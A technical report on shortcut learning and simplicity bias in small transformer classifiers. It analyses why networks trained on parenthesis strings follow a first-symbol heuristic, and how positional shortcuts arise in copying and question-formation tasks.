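# The First-Symbol Heuristic: Shortcut Learning and Simplicity Bias in Sequence Classifiers

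## What a shortcut is, and when training data cannot rule it out

A sequence classifier is a model that reads a string of symbols and outputs one label for the whole string. Examples include a spam filter that labels an email "spam" or "not spam" and a program that reads a row of parentheses and outputs True if they balance. Most sequence classifiers are now neural networks. Developers supply labelled examples instead of writing the decision rule by hand, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels.

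Training need not produce the function the developers intended. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails on shifted inputs where the intended rule still holds. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a plain example, using small networks trained on strings of parentheses. On unfamiliar strings, some of the networks answered True if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and False otherwise. That rule, FIRST-SYMBOL, is right on only about 75% of the training distribution, yet the same networks scored 99% or more there, so they must also compute something else.

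### From a string to a label

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally describes how a transformer works as a classifier. The input is a string of tokens, which for parentheses are the individual symbols. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, by adding a part that depends on the symbol to a part that depends on its position in the string. An opening parenthesis in position 1 therefore starts out as a different vector from one in position 9.

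The vectors then pass through one or more layers. Each layer contains attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores every position j by the match between i's query and j's key:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d, where d is the length of the key.

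The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(score) by the sum of all the exp(score) terms. The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. Several heads can run in parallel with different weights, and the layer adds their outputs to the vector already at that position. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

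In the kind of transformer that Li and colleagues used, masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position can use the whole string, so the label is computed there. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses the same convention in its definition of a recogniser, which adds an end-of-sequence token after the last symbol and computes the answer from the vector at that token. A final formula converts the vector to a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs True if the number is at least one half.

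*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for setting a transformer's weights by hand, and two of them show how such a machine could compute a rule about parentheses. In the first, a head gives position 1 a much higher score than any other position and so copies the first symbol's value to the end. The copy is approximate because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but the error shrinks exponentially as the lead in score grows. If the top score leads all others by γ among n positions, the attention weights differ by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total from putting all the attention on position 1. With 42 positions, the input length in Li and colleagues' experiment, and a lead of 10, that bound is 84 × e^(−10), or about 0.004.

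In the second recipe, a head weights all positions equally. An opening parenthesis has the value +1, a closing one −1 and the special tokens 0, so the average is zero exactly when there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written transformer for brackets whose first layer works this way. Because of masking, the average at each position covers only the string up to that point, so it equals the nesting depth there divided by the position number. A second layer uses the depths to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

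Picking up the first symbol takes only one head, as does comparing the counts. Checking the order of the parentheses takes a second layer, at least with this approach. The recipes prove that suitable weights exist, but which weights training finds is an empirical question.

### Sixteen strings

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data and are sampled in the same way. Developers usually create an ID test set by randomly holding out some of their examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or are sampled differently. The relevant OOD data here are inputs on which rules that agree on every training example give different answers.

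Strings of four parentheses show how training data can fail to rule out a shortcut. The rule EQUAL-COUNT is True if a string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The rule NESTED is True if the counts are equal and no prefix has more closing than opening parentheses, which is the usual meaning of "balanced". Of the sixteen strings of length four, both rules give True for `(())` and `()()` and False for the ten with unequal counts. If those twelve strings are the training set, both rules fit it perfectly. The rules disagree on the other four strings, which have equal counts but are not balanced.

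| String left out of training | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Equal counts and first symbol `(` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | True | False | True |
| `)(()` | True | False | False |
| `)()(` | True | False | False |
| `))((` | True | False | False |

All three rules in the table classify the twelve training strings perfectly. The training labels do not determine the output on the other four strings, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data. A network with 100% training accuracy could be computing any of them. An ID test cannot distinguish them either, because if two of the twelve strings are moved into a test set, all sixteen functions still classify them correctly.

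The gap grows with string length. Among strings of length 40 with equal counts, only one in 21 is properly nested, which leaves about 131 billion strings on which EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree. A training set that omits all of these strings carries no information about them, however many examples it has. The standard guarantees of learning theory bound the error only on new samples from the training distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that two rules can have comparable guarantees and still disagree everywhere outside that distribution.

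The architecture, the training procedure and chance determine which of the rules that fit the labels a network learns. Trained networks tend to learn the simpler ones, which is known as simplicity bias.

### The intended rule

The current use of the word "shortcut" comes largely from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). Researchers had already described many failures of this kind under separate names, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues from its questioner. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were largely one phenomenon, long familiar in psychology. They retell a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

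Their taxonomy sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data, and others fit it but fail on an in-distribution test set. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail out of distribution, while the intended solution passes all three. In their example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the layout changed, so it had learned location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would one based on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

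Calling shape the right answer, as most people would, is a judgment about the task. For someone who wanted to detect locations, the network was correct. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that no network could infer it from those training pictures.

The same goes for parentheses. EQUAL-COUNT is a shortcut if the developer wants balanced strings, but if the developer wants equal counts, it is the intended rule and NESTED fails on `))((`. Li and colleagues score OOD answers against NESTED, so a network that applies EQUAL-COUNT perfectly gets 0%. That score reflects the choice of NESTED as the correct rule as much as a failure of the network. FIRST-SYMBOL makes errors under either intention. On the four strings in the table, it agrees with NESTED three times and with EQUAL-COUNT once.

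### Three ways a shortcut can fit

The share of the training data that the shortcut explains by itself strongly affects how it can survive training and where anyone could notice it. Three cases need separate treatment.

(a) The shortcut by itself fits all the training data. Examples are the star and moon network, and EQUAL-COUNT when NESTED is the intended rule. The shortcut never produces an error in training, so nothing pushes the network away from it. Yang, Li and colleagues give an example with graphs, meaning points joined by lines. The intended rule is True if two marked points lie opposite each other on a single ring. In every False training example, the two points are on separate rings, so a coarser rule, True if the points are connected at all, also gives the right label every time. Yang, Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training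 input and has a shorter description, which restricts the word to case (a). *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) cites several brittle solutions that transformers have found for copying, arithmetic and sorting, often by using positional information poorly.

(b) The shortcut fits most of the training data. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass under them. Most photographs of cows show grass, but some show a beach. Suppose 5% of the cow pictures have no grass. A network that relied on grass alone would get those wrong, both in training and on an ID test. The training errors would push the network somewhat towards learning another feature or memorising the exceptions. The ID errors would be a faint sign of the shortcut, because they would all fall on the same sort of picture.

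(c) The shortcut fits only part of the training data, other parts of the network handle the rest, and the shortcut becomes visible only on shifted inputs. FIRST-SYMBOL is the prime example. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, so the rule classifies all the positive examples correctly. By symmetry, half of the strings with unequal counts also begin with one, and the rule gets those wrong (five out of ten at length four). With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in Li and colleagues' data, its accuracy is 75%.

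The last column of the table shows how 75% and near-perfect accuracy are compatible. A network that computed "equal counts and first symbol `(`" would make no errors in training, because checking the counts would correct every mistake caused by relying on the first symbol. The counts are always equal in the OOD strings, so the first symbol alone would decide the answer, and the network's output would match FIRST-SYMBOL on every one of them. This is only one function with the right behaviour, and it is not evidence of what any trained network computes internally. But it shows that a high ID score is not evidence against such a rule.

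Strictly speaking, the shortcut in case (c) is the network's whole function, since FIRST-SYMBOL by itself hardly "works on the training distribution". Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL a heuristic, which is the better word for the part of that function that determines the OOD answers.

### Memorisation, label noise and shortcuts to automata

A network that has memorised its training examples also has perfect training accuracy, but it fails on new ID examples, where a shortcut still works. This distinction is less clear when the training domain is tiny. Yang, Li and colleagues consider strings of 0s and 1s, with the intended rule "some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s", and a training set of all strings up to length four. Only `01` and `0011` are positive. A rule that lists those two strings is a lookup table, which is memorisation by any ordinary standard, but no ID test can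 detect it because the training set contains every string in the domain. The rule fails only on longer strings, such as `000111`.

Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong label. Even the intended rule then cannot reach 100% training accuracy, so a network that does must have learned the wrong labels too. Shortcuts can arise even when every label is correct, as in the four-symbol example, where all twelve labels are correct under both rules. The two problems can still look alike in case (b), because a correctly labelled cow on a beach has the same effect on a rule based only on grass as a mislabelled picture does.

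"Shortcut" also has a second technical meaning, close to the opposite of the first. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study networks that imitate an automaton, a device with a finite set of states that updates its state with each input symbol. A simple automaton tracks parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The step-by-step method flips a bit at each 1, which takes T steps for T symbols. A transformer can instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the sum is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T and it gives the correct states for every input of length T. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers is proportional to log T.

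On the project page for their paper, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguish this meaning of "shortcut" from the cow-and-grass one and describe their shortcuts as desirable because they save computation. They use the word to describe how a network computes an answer, while this report uses it to describe which answers the network gives.

A trained network can be a shortcut in both senses. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of 40 symbols. Each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so most strings had around twenty 1s. Accuracy dropped markedly on strings of the same length with far more or far fewer 1s. Strings with many 1s were rare in training, which explains the drop on those strings. The drop on strings with few 1s needs another explanation, because small running totals were common in training, occurring near the start of every string. Liu and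 colleagues suggest that the networks relied on the correlation between a symbol's position and the number of 1s up to that point. When they randomly shifted the position encodings during training, accuracy on strings with few 1s improved considerably, as would be expected if the networks had relied on that correlation.

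## The first-symbol heuristic in parenthesis classifiers

The experiment was designed around two rules, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, and did not include FIRST-SYMBOL. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network's inner workings on familiar inputs help to predict its answers on unfamiliar ones. They needed many networks that agreed on the training distribution and disagreed elsewhere, so they trained 270 small transformers on data they built to fit both rules. On the unfamiliar strings, some of the networks followed neither rule.

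### The rules as statements about depth

Take a string of n parentheses and let the depth d(j) be the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones among the first j symbols. All three rules depend only on depth:

- FIRST-SYMBOL is True exactly when d(1) = 1.
- EQUAL-COUNT is True exactly when d(n) = 0.
- NESTED is True exactly when d(n) = 0 and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n.

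In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw each string as a path that steps up at every opening parenthesis and down at every closing one. EQUAL-COUNT is True if the path ends at the height where it started, and NESTED is True if the path also never goes below that height. FIRST-SYMBOL is True if the first step is up. The path for `())(()` has heights 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so FIRST-SYMBOL and EQUAL-COUNT give True and NESTED gives False.

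FIRST-SYMBOL checks one small part of what NESTED checks, the condition d(j) ≥ 0 at j = 1. The depth after one symbol is either 1 or −1, so this condition holds exactly when the string begins with an opening parenthesis.

### The data

Li and colleagues drew each string's length from a binomial distribution centred on 20, with a maximum of 40. All the lengths are even, so a network cannot reject a string just because it has an odd number of symbols. For a True example, they chose uniformly at random from the properly nested strings of that length. For a False example, they chose each symbol at random with equal probability and discarded the string if it had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.

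The training set has 200,000 distinct strings, half True and half False. Each network trained on the set five times, in five different orders, for a total of a million examples. The ID validation set has another 1,000 strings of the same kind. The OOD test set has 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. Li and colleagues made these by shuffling the parentheses and discarding any nested results.

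Some of the False training strings are hard to classify. At length 20, about 39% of the strings with unequal counts have eleven symbols of one kind and nine of the other, so a network that counts only roughly would make many errors on them. But string length is a cue to the label that has nothing to do with parentheses. Only 23,713 nested strings of length 20 or less exist, and the training set needs 100,000 distinct ones, so at least 76% of the True strings must be longer than 20 symbols. If the False strings follow the binomial distribution, only about 37% of them are that long. The rule "True if the string has more than 20 symbols" would then classify about 69% of the training set correctly, which is not far below FIRST-SYMBOL. The figures in this paragraph are this report's own calculations, and those about length use the sampling procedure and the Catalan numbers explained below.

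*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids True-or-False classification of nested strings because it is difficult to design negative examples that rule out shortcuts. Its networks instead predict, after every symbol, which symbols could legally come next, and training them requires only correct strings. Li and colleagues, however, needed a dataset that allowed at least one shortcut, since otherwise they would have had nothing to compare.

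### What each rule scores

On the ID data, FIRST-SYMBOL gets all the True strings right and half of the False ones. The half is exact in expectation, because swapping each parenthesis for its opposite turns a string with unequal counts into an equally probable one with the other first symbol. The expected accuracy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If NESTED was the intended rule, only EQUAL-COUNT among the three rules reaches full training accuracy and then fails on the OOD strings.

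The OOD score takes a little more counting. Strings with k pairs have 2k symbols, and C(2k, k) of them have equal counts, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose which k symbols are the opening ones. Some of these strings are not nested, which means that their paths reach depth −1 at some point. Take such a string and flip every symbol after the first arrival at −1. The original path climbed from −1 back to 0, so the new one goes from −1 down to −2 and has k − 1 opening and k + 1 closing parentheses. Any string with those counts must pass through −1 on its way down, and flipping it after that point gives back exactly one original. The number of strings that have equal counts but are not nested is therefore

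C(2k, k − 1) = C(2k, k) × k/(k + 1).

The other C(2k, k)/(k + 1) strings are the nested ones, and this is the k-th Catalan number.

On an OOD string the right answer by NESTED is always False, so FIRST-SYMBOL is right exactly when the string begins with a closing parenthesis. Half of all equal-count strings begin that way. None of those is nested, so all of them belong to the OOD pool. The accuracy of FIRST-SYMBOL at k pairs is

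[C(2k, k)/2] ÷ [C(2k, k) × k/(k + 1)] = (k + 1)/(2k).

For k = 10, the centre of the length distribution, 92,378 of the 167,960 strings begin with a closing parenthesis, or 55%. For k = 2, three of the four left-out strings do, and for k = 20 the figure is 52.5%. Averaging over the binomial distribution of lengths gives about 55.1%. The score stays above one half because removing the nested strings from the pool removes only strings that begin with an opening parenthesis. Li and colleagues report that the networks in the unexpected group score about 55%, and that about 55% of their OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis.

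A table of other rules shows how much can be inferred from a score. All the figures are this report's own calculations, and the OOD column is for strings of ten pairs of parentheses.

| Rule | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy by NESTED |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST-SYMBOL | 75% | 55% |
| EQUAL-COUNT | 100% | 0% |
| NESTED | 100% | 100% |
| Equal counts and first symbol `(` | 100% | 55% |
| Equal counts, first symbol `(` and last symbol `)` | 100% | 81% |
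| Always False | 50% | 100% |

Since NESTED gives False on every OOD string, OOD accuracy here is the share of OOD strings that a network rejects. A network that rejected every string would score 100%, and its failure would be visible only in its ID score. A rule that checks only the counts and the first and last symbols scores 81%. High OOD accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for NESTED than it may seem.

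Li and colleagues found that the networks in this group gave nearly identical answers on each string, and that these answers followed the first symbol. The accuracies alone would not identify FIRST-SYMBOL, because by symmetry a rule that accepts a string if its last symbol is a closing parenthesis also gets 75% ID and 55% OOD. The input format may help explain why the networks relied on the first symbol rather than the last. A start marker precedes every string, so the first symbol always has the same position number, while the last symbol's position changes with the string's length.

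### How the 270 networks behaved

The population covers all eighteen combinations of depth (one, two or three layers), width (two or four attention heads per layer) and weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Weight decay is a training penalty that shrinks weights unless large values reduce the loss. Li and colleagues trained fifteen networks for each combination, pairing each of five random starting points for the weights with each of three random orders of the data. Each position's vector has 64 numbers, so a layer of this standard design has roughly 50,000 weights (own arithmetic).

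All 270 networks settled at 99% accuracy or more on the ID validation set, the slowest after 900,000 examples. Despite these similar scores, their accuracy on the OOD strings ranged from 0% to 100%.

Li and colleagues compared the networks' output probabilities on the OOD strings using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. They identified three clusters: networks that accept nearly all the strings, as EQUAL-COUNT does; networks that reject most of them, as NESTED does; and the FIRST-SYMBOL group. The next table gives counts by depth, with 90 networks in each column.

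| Behaviour on the OOD strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every string (0% accuracy) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers according to the first symbol | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects at least 90% of strings | 0 | 15 | 13 |

All 18 networks in the middle row come from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. In an earlier version of the paper, one passage puts 12 networks in this group, and another puts 15.6% of the one-layer networks in it, which would be 14. The edge of the cluster may be partly a matter of judgement, but in both versions all its members are one-layer networks trained without weight decay. The 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay all ended on EQUAL-COUNT, with an OOD accuracy of exactly 0%. By subtraction, only one of the 30 without weight decay accepted every OOD string. The remaining eleven presumably accepted most of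 the strings but not all, since Li and colleagues describe the one-layer accuracies as having only two peaks, at 0% and about 55%.

On familiar data, the 18 networks must have distinguished an 11–9 split of opening and closing parentheses from a 10–10 split, at least well enough to reject the unbalanced strings that begin with an opening parenthesis. Yet when the counts were equal and the order was wrong, their answers depended on the first symbol. Li and colleagues suspect that this heuristic is left over from early training.

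They take the clusters as support for an earlier claim that networks either follow a systematic rule or do not, with little in between. The evidence is good for one-layer networks but much less clear for deeper ones. Among the 90 two-layer networks, the most common accuracy is around 90%, but about 73 networks score between 20% and 90%, and about two score below 20%. Among the three-layer networks, 20 score below 10%, 13 score at least 90%, and 57 fall in between. Only three transformers of any depth reject every OOD string, as NESTED requires. Most of the networks labeled "NESTED" therefore fit the label only loosely, and many may be applying a partial check that catches most bad strings.

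The results over the course of training support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues counted a network as having settled on EQUAL-COUNT if its OOD accuracy stayed at or below 20% for nearly all of the rest of training, and on NESTED if it stayed at or above 80%. Only 53% of the transformers met either criterion. Some of the other 47% followed FIRST-SYMBOL, but only 18 networks did so, which is under 7% of the population.

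### Depth

Depth had the clearest effect. No one-layer network came close to NESTED, most two-layer networks tended towards it, and the three-layer networks spread over almost the whole range.

A plausible explanation for the one-layer networks' failure to learn NESTED is that they had only one round of attention. The recipe for nested parentheses given by Yang and colleagues needs a second round, which collects any negative balances at the last position after the first round has computed them. The one-layer networks did have enough heads to compare the counts and pick up the first symbol in parallel. Li and colleagues also found no head in any network's first layer whose attention followed the depth. However, the recipe does not prove that one round is too few, and the failure of 90 networks to learn NESTED is evidence about training as well as about what the architecture can express.

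Three-layer networks ended up near EQUAL-COUNT more often than two-layer networks did. This difference cannot be a matter of capacity in the same way, because a third layer can pass its input through unchanged, so a three-layer network can compute anything that a two-layer network of the same width can. Li and colleagues describe the preference for nesting as an inverted U, low at one layer, highest at two and lower again at three, and point to earlier work with a similar pattern.

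Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a related contrast between one and two layers after deliberately planting a first-position shortcut. They trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the first integer alone gave the right answer. On test examples where the first integer always gave the wrong answer, 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% accuracy at some point in training, compared with 3% to 7% of the one-layer networks. The parallel with Li and colleagues' results is only partial. A network that relied on the first integer alone would get a tenth of Chou and Hoang's training data wrong, whereas Li and colleagues' one-layer networks had learned to classify their training data correctly and used the first symbol only on other inputs.

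### Weight decay, chance and width

Weight decay changed the distribution of OOD accuracy significantly at every depth. With one or three layers it made EQUAL-COUNT more common. With two layers it favoured NESTED, and Li and colleagues class all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay as following that rule. In general, weight decay made networks of the same kind more alike. This effect was strongest with one layer, where any non-zero weight decay in the sweep removed the FIRST-SYMBOL group. Those networks' accuracy by the NESTED standard fell from about 55% to 0%, although they now applied a rule that fits all the training data.

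Networks with identical settings could still differ widely in OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues varied either the starting weights or the order of the data and held everything else fixed. In the largest share of these comparisons, OOD accuracy shifted by at least 10 percentage points, and the biggest shifts exceeded 90 points. Starting weights and data order had about equal effects on OOD accuracy, and neither affected ID accuracy.

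Using four heads instead of two, with the same number of weights, made no significant difference at any depth.

The fifteen networks in each setting share five sets of starting weights and three data orders, so they are not independent trials. This makes the proportion of FIRST-SYMBOL networks uncertain. Even if the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay were independent, 18 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 75% (95% interval, own arithmetic). The sample does show that the outcome is common under those settings but not inevitable.

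Wang and Murfet partially replicated the study by training 100 new networks on the original data, with ten starting points and ten data orders. OOD accuracy averaged 31% and again had two peaks, with most networks following EQUAL-COUNT and some following NESTED. The original networks they used for comparison had three layers, four heads and a weight decay of 0.001, a setting in which Li and colleagues had found no FIRST-SYMBOL networks. The replication therefore supports the split between the two main rules but provides no evidence about the first-symbol heuristic.

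### The comparison with LSTMs

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the task. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. This design is well suited to tracking depth, since the network can add one at an opening parenthesis, subtract one at a closing one, and record whether the depth has ever been negative. A transformer has to reconstruct the sequence of depths by attending over the whole string.

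Every LSTM that reached 99% ID accuracy also scored above 60% on the OOD strings, so none of them had learned EQUAL-COUNT. This 60% floor puts the LSTMs nearer to NESTED than to EQUAL-COUNT, but it doesn't show that each of them checks every prefix. It is only five points above the score of FIRST-SYMBOL and well below the 81% that a check of the counts and the two ends would score. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li et al.), which analyzes the same 270 transformers, concludes that LSTMs consistently learn the hierarchical rule, which is a stronger claim than the 60% floor supports. The LSTMs did differ from the transformers, though. With the same training data and ID accuracy, 66 of the 270 transformers accepted every badly ordered string, and no LSTM came near to doing so.

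### How far the result reaches

The largest of these transformers has about 150,000 weights in its layers, and the alphabet has two symbols. Li and colleagues caution that larger networks may vary less from one random seed to another, and that single attention heads may matter less in them. FIRST-SYMBOL appeared only in networks with one layer and no weight decay, which are unusual outside research of this kind. Its absence from the two- and three-layer networks is another reason not to expect this exact behaviour in a deep model, though deep models could still learn more complicated heuristics.

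The current version of the paper adds a second population of 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammar moves "does" to the front, and one that moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the correct one to move. All 79 models had perfect ID accuracy, but they differed in which rule they followed on sentences like this one, even though little besides the random seed differed between them. This extends the comparison between a linear rule and a hierarchical one to larger models and a task closer to natural language. Unlike FIRST-SYMBOL, however, the first-auxiliary rule fits every training sentence, as both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED do with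 parentheses, so it can account for a model's perfect training score by itself.

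## Positional shortcuts that fit the whole training set

A positional shortcut reads the symbol at a fixed or computable position, regardless of the surrounding content. FIRST-SYMBOL is a positional shortcut that fits only part of the training data. Others fit every training example, but the data can still affect whether a network learns them.

### Copying from the midpoint

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata and colleagues study a copying task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each string contains a special token, the trigger, twice. The network reads as far as the second trigger and must output the token that came right after the first. In `7 2 9 # 5 8 3 6 #`, where `#` is the trigger, the answer is 5. This is still sequence classification, with one label for each possible answer token.

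Suppose ℓ₁ filler tokens come before the first trigger and ℓ₂ filler tokens lie between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is then at position ℓ₁ + 2, and the second trigger is at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3. In every training string the two gaps have the same length ℓ, so T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at

ℓ + 2 = (T + 1)/2.

In the example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can therefore locate the answer from the position of the last token alone, without finding the first trigger.

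The intended solution is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. The induction head and the midpoint rule both have 100% training accuracy, but only the induction head works when the gaps differ. In `7 # 5 8 3 6 2 9 #`, the second trigger is still at position 9 and the answer is still 5, but the token at position 5 is now 3, so the midpoint rule outputs 3.

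### What one gradient step stores

Kawata and colleagues analyse a network with a single attention layer. Each token's vector has three blocks, which record the token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. A single matrix W replaces the separate query and key matrices, so the attention score between an earlier vector x and the final vector y is xᵀWy. W starts at zero, so the network at first attends equally to all T positions.

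Training consists of two large gradient steps, each of which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The first changes only the value weights, and the network learns roughly that a token present in the string is more likely to be the answer than one that is absent. The second changes W, linking the features of the final vector to those of the answer's vector, because attending to the answer's position reduces the error.

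With ℓ = 3, the final vector always has the features "position 9" and "this token is the trigger". The answer's vector always has "position 5" and "the previous token is the trigger". Its own identity varies from string to string and largely averages out. The step therefore stores two useful associations at once:

- from position 9 to position 5, which is the positional shortcut;
- from "this token is the trigger" to "the previous token is the trigger", which is the induction head.

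Both have strength proportional to 1/T, because the untrained network spreads its attention over T positions. The step also links position 9 to position 6, whose vector records the answer as the previous token. Kawata and colleagues omit two further links, which mix positions with tokens, from their simplified explanation.

On training strings, the two associations lead to the same token. On `7 # 5 8 3 6 2 9 #`, the first draws attention to positions 5 and 6 and the second to position 3, so the output depends on the relative strength of the two associations.

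### The max-sum ratio

Now let the gap length vary between training strings, with probability q_ℓ for length ℓ. The positional shortcut needs a separate link for each length: from 9 to 5, from 11 to 6, from 13 to 7 and so on. Only strings of one length strengthen each link, so its strength is proportional to q_ℓ/T. The induction head uses the same link at every length, and all the strings strengthen it. Since T grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction head is about

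R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) ÷ Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

Kawata and colleagues call R the max-sum ratio. It equals 1 when all the strings have the same gap length and falls as the lengths become more varied. For ten equally likely lengths starting at 10, R is 1/10 divided by the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19, or 0.1/0.719 ≈ 0.14. The table gives other values, calculated for this report.

| Number of equally likely gap lengths | R, shortest gap 10 | R, shortest gap 1 |
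|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Starting from longer gaps lowers the ratio because it brings the values of 1/ℓ closer together. When gaps start at 1, the shortest strings contribute far more than the rest, and adding longer strings barely reduces their share.

If m tokens can serve as triggers, each appears in only 1/m of the strings, so its induction link is 1/m as strong, while the positional links are unaffected. The induction head should therefore dominate when R is below roughly 1/m.

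The main theorem assumes unlimited training data and establishes two thresholds for R, both of order 1/m. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length. If R is above the upper one, the network fails on at least some strings with unequal gaps. The theorem does not specify the thresholds' exact values or the network's behavior between them.

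If the threshold were exactly 1/m, ten triggers would require R to be below 0.1. Seventeen equally likely gap lengths would be enough if the shortest was 10, but more than 12,000 would be needed if the shortest was 1 (own arithmetic). Kawata and colleagues also show that, if computation grows with the square of string length, the distribution that meets the 1/m condition with the least computation per string makes the probability of each gap proportional to its length, from 1 up to m. For ten triggers the probabilities are 1/55, 2/55 and so on up to 10/55, which makes all the terms q_ℓ/ℓ equal and R exactly 0.1. The proof of the theorem assumes gaps of at least four tokens, so this distribution indicates the right shape more than the exact probabilities to use.

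The midpoint rule is correct on every training string, however varied the gaps are. Variety makes the rule harder to learn only because this network cannot learn to halve a number in one step and has to store the rule as a table with one entry for each length. FIRST-SYMBOL would presumably avoid this problem because it reads the same position in every string, so strings of all lengths could strengthen the same link.

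### Evidence from trained networks

Kawata and colleagues examined the weights of a network trained with two triggers and a vocabulary of 16 tokens. When every gap had length 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the trigger links were comparatively weak. When the gaps ranged from 3 to 8, which lowers R from 1 to 0.27 (calculated for this report), the trigger links dominated.

They then trained one-layer networks on many ranges of gap lengths between 3 and 15 and tested each on 1,024 strings with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased, and networks with more triggers needed a wider range. The errors also fitted the theory. Some networks output the token at the midpoint, and others output the token at the answer's position in the shortest training strings, regardless of where the second trigger was. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.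 The shortest strings have the strongest positional links, so the 1/ℓ weighting would predict the second error. Some of these outputs would match by chance, but the pattern is better evidence for positional links than low accuracy alone.

The theory greatly simplifies both the model and its training. A standard transformer typically needs two layers for an induction head, one to record which token came before each position and one to search for the trigger. Here the input vectors already include the previous token, so the network doesn't need the first layer. The theorem also covers only two large training steps, whereas ordinary training takes thousands of small ones. In a version for finite data, the required number of examples grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size. For 16 tokens, that is over a million before other factors, while the one-layer experiments used 8,192. The condition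 is sufficient but not necessary, so the experiments extend the result beyond what the proof guarantees.

A further experiment removed several of the simplifications. It used three-layer transformers with feed-forward networks and separate queries and keys, trained with the standard AdamW optimizer. The vectors no longer included the previous token. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced the positional errors, though the transition was less sharp. Kawata and colleagues stopped each run once its ID accuracy passed 90%, so the experiment shows which rule these networks tend to learn first, and longer training might have changed the outcome. All of the networks encoded absolute positions. Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts arise when a transformer instead encodes relative positions (the distances between tokens).

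### Moving the first auxiliary

The question-formation task that Li and colleagues gave their 79 language models has a similar ambiguity. Both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main-clause auxiliary" turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", and the two rules agree on every other training question. The first-auxiliary rule is less strictly positional than the midpoint rule, because the model has to recognise auxiliaries before it can pick the first.

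In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied which training data lead to which rule. They trained six-layer transformers on an existing dataset that mixes questions with a second task, in which the model repeats a statement. The copied statements can include centre-embedded sentences, where a clause separates the subject from its verb ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). Copying such a sentence does not show which auxiliary a question should move. The other copied statements are right-branching, with any extra clause after the main verb.

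Qin and colleagues changed only the copied statements in the training data, kept all the questions, and trained models from 50 random seeds on each version. Every model had 100% in-distribution accuracy. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models learned the main-clause rule, whether or not the data included right-branching statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the main-clause rule.

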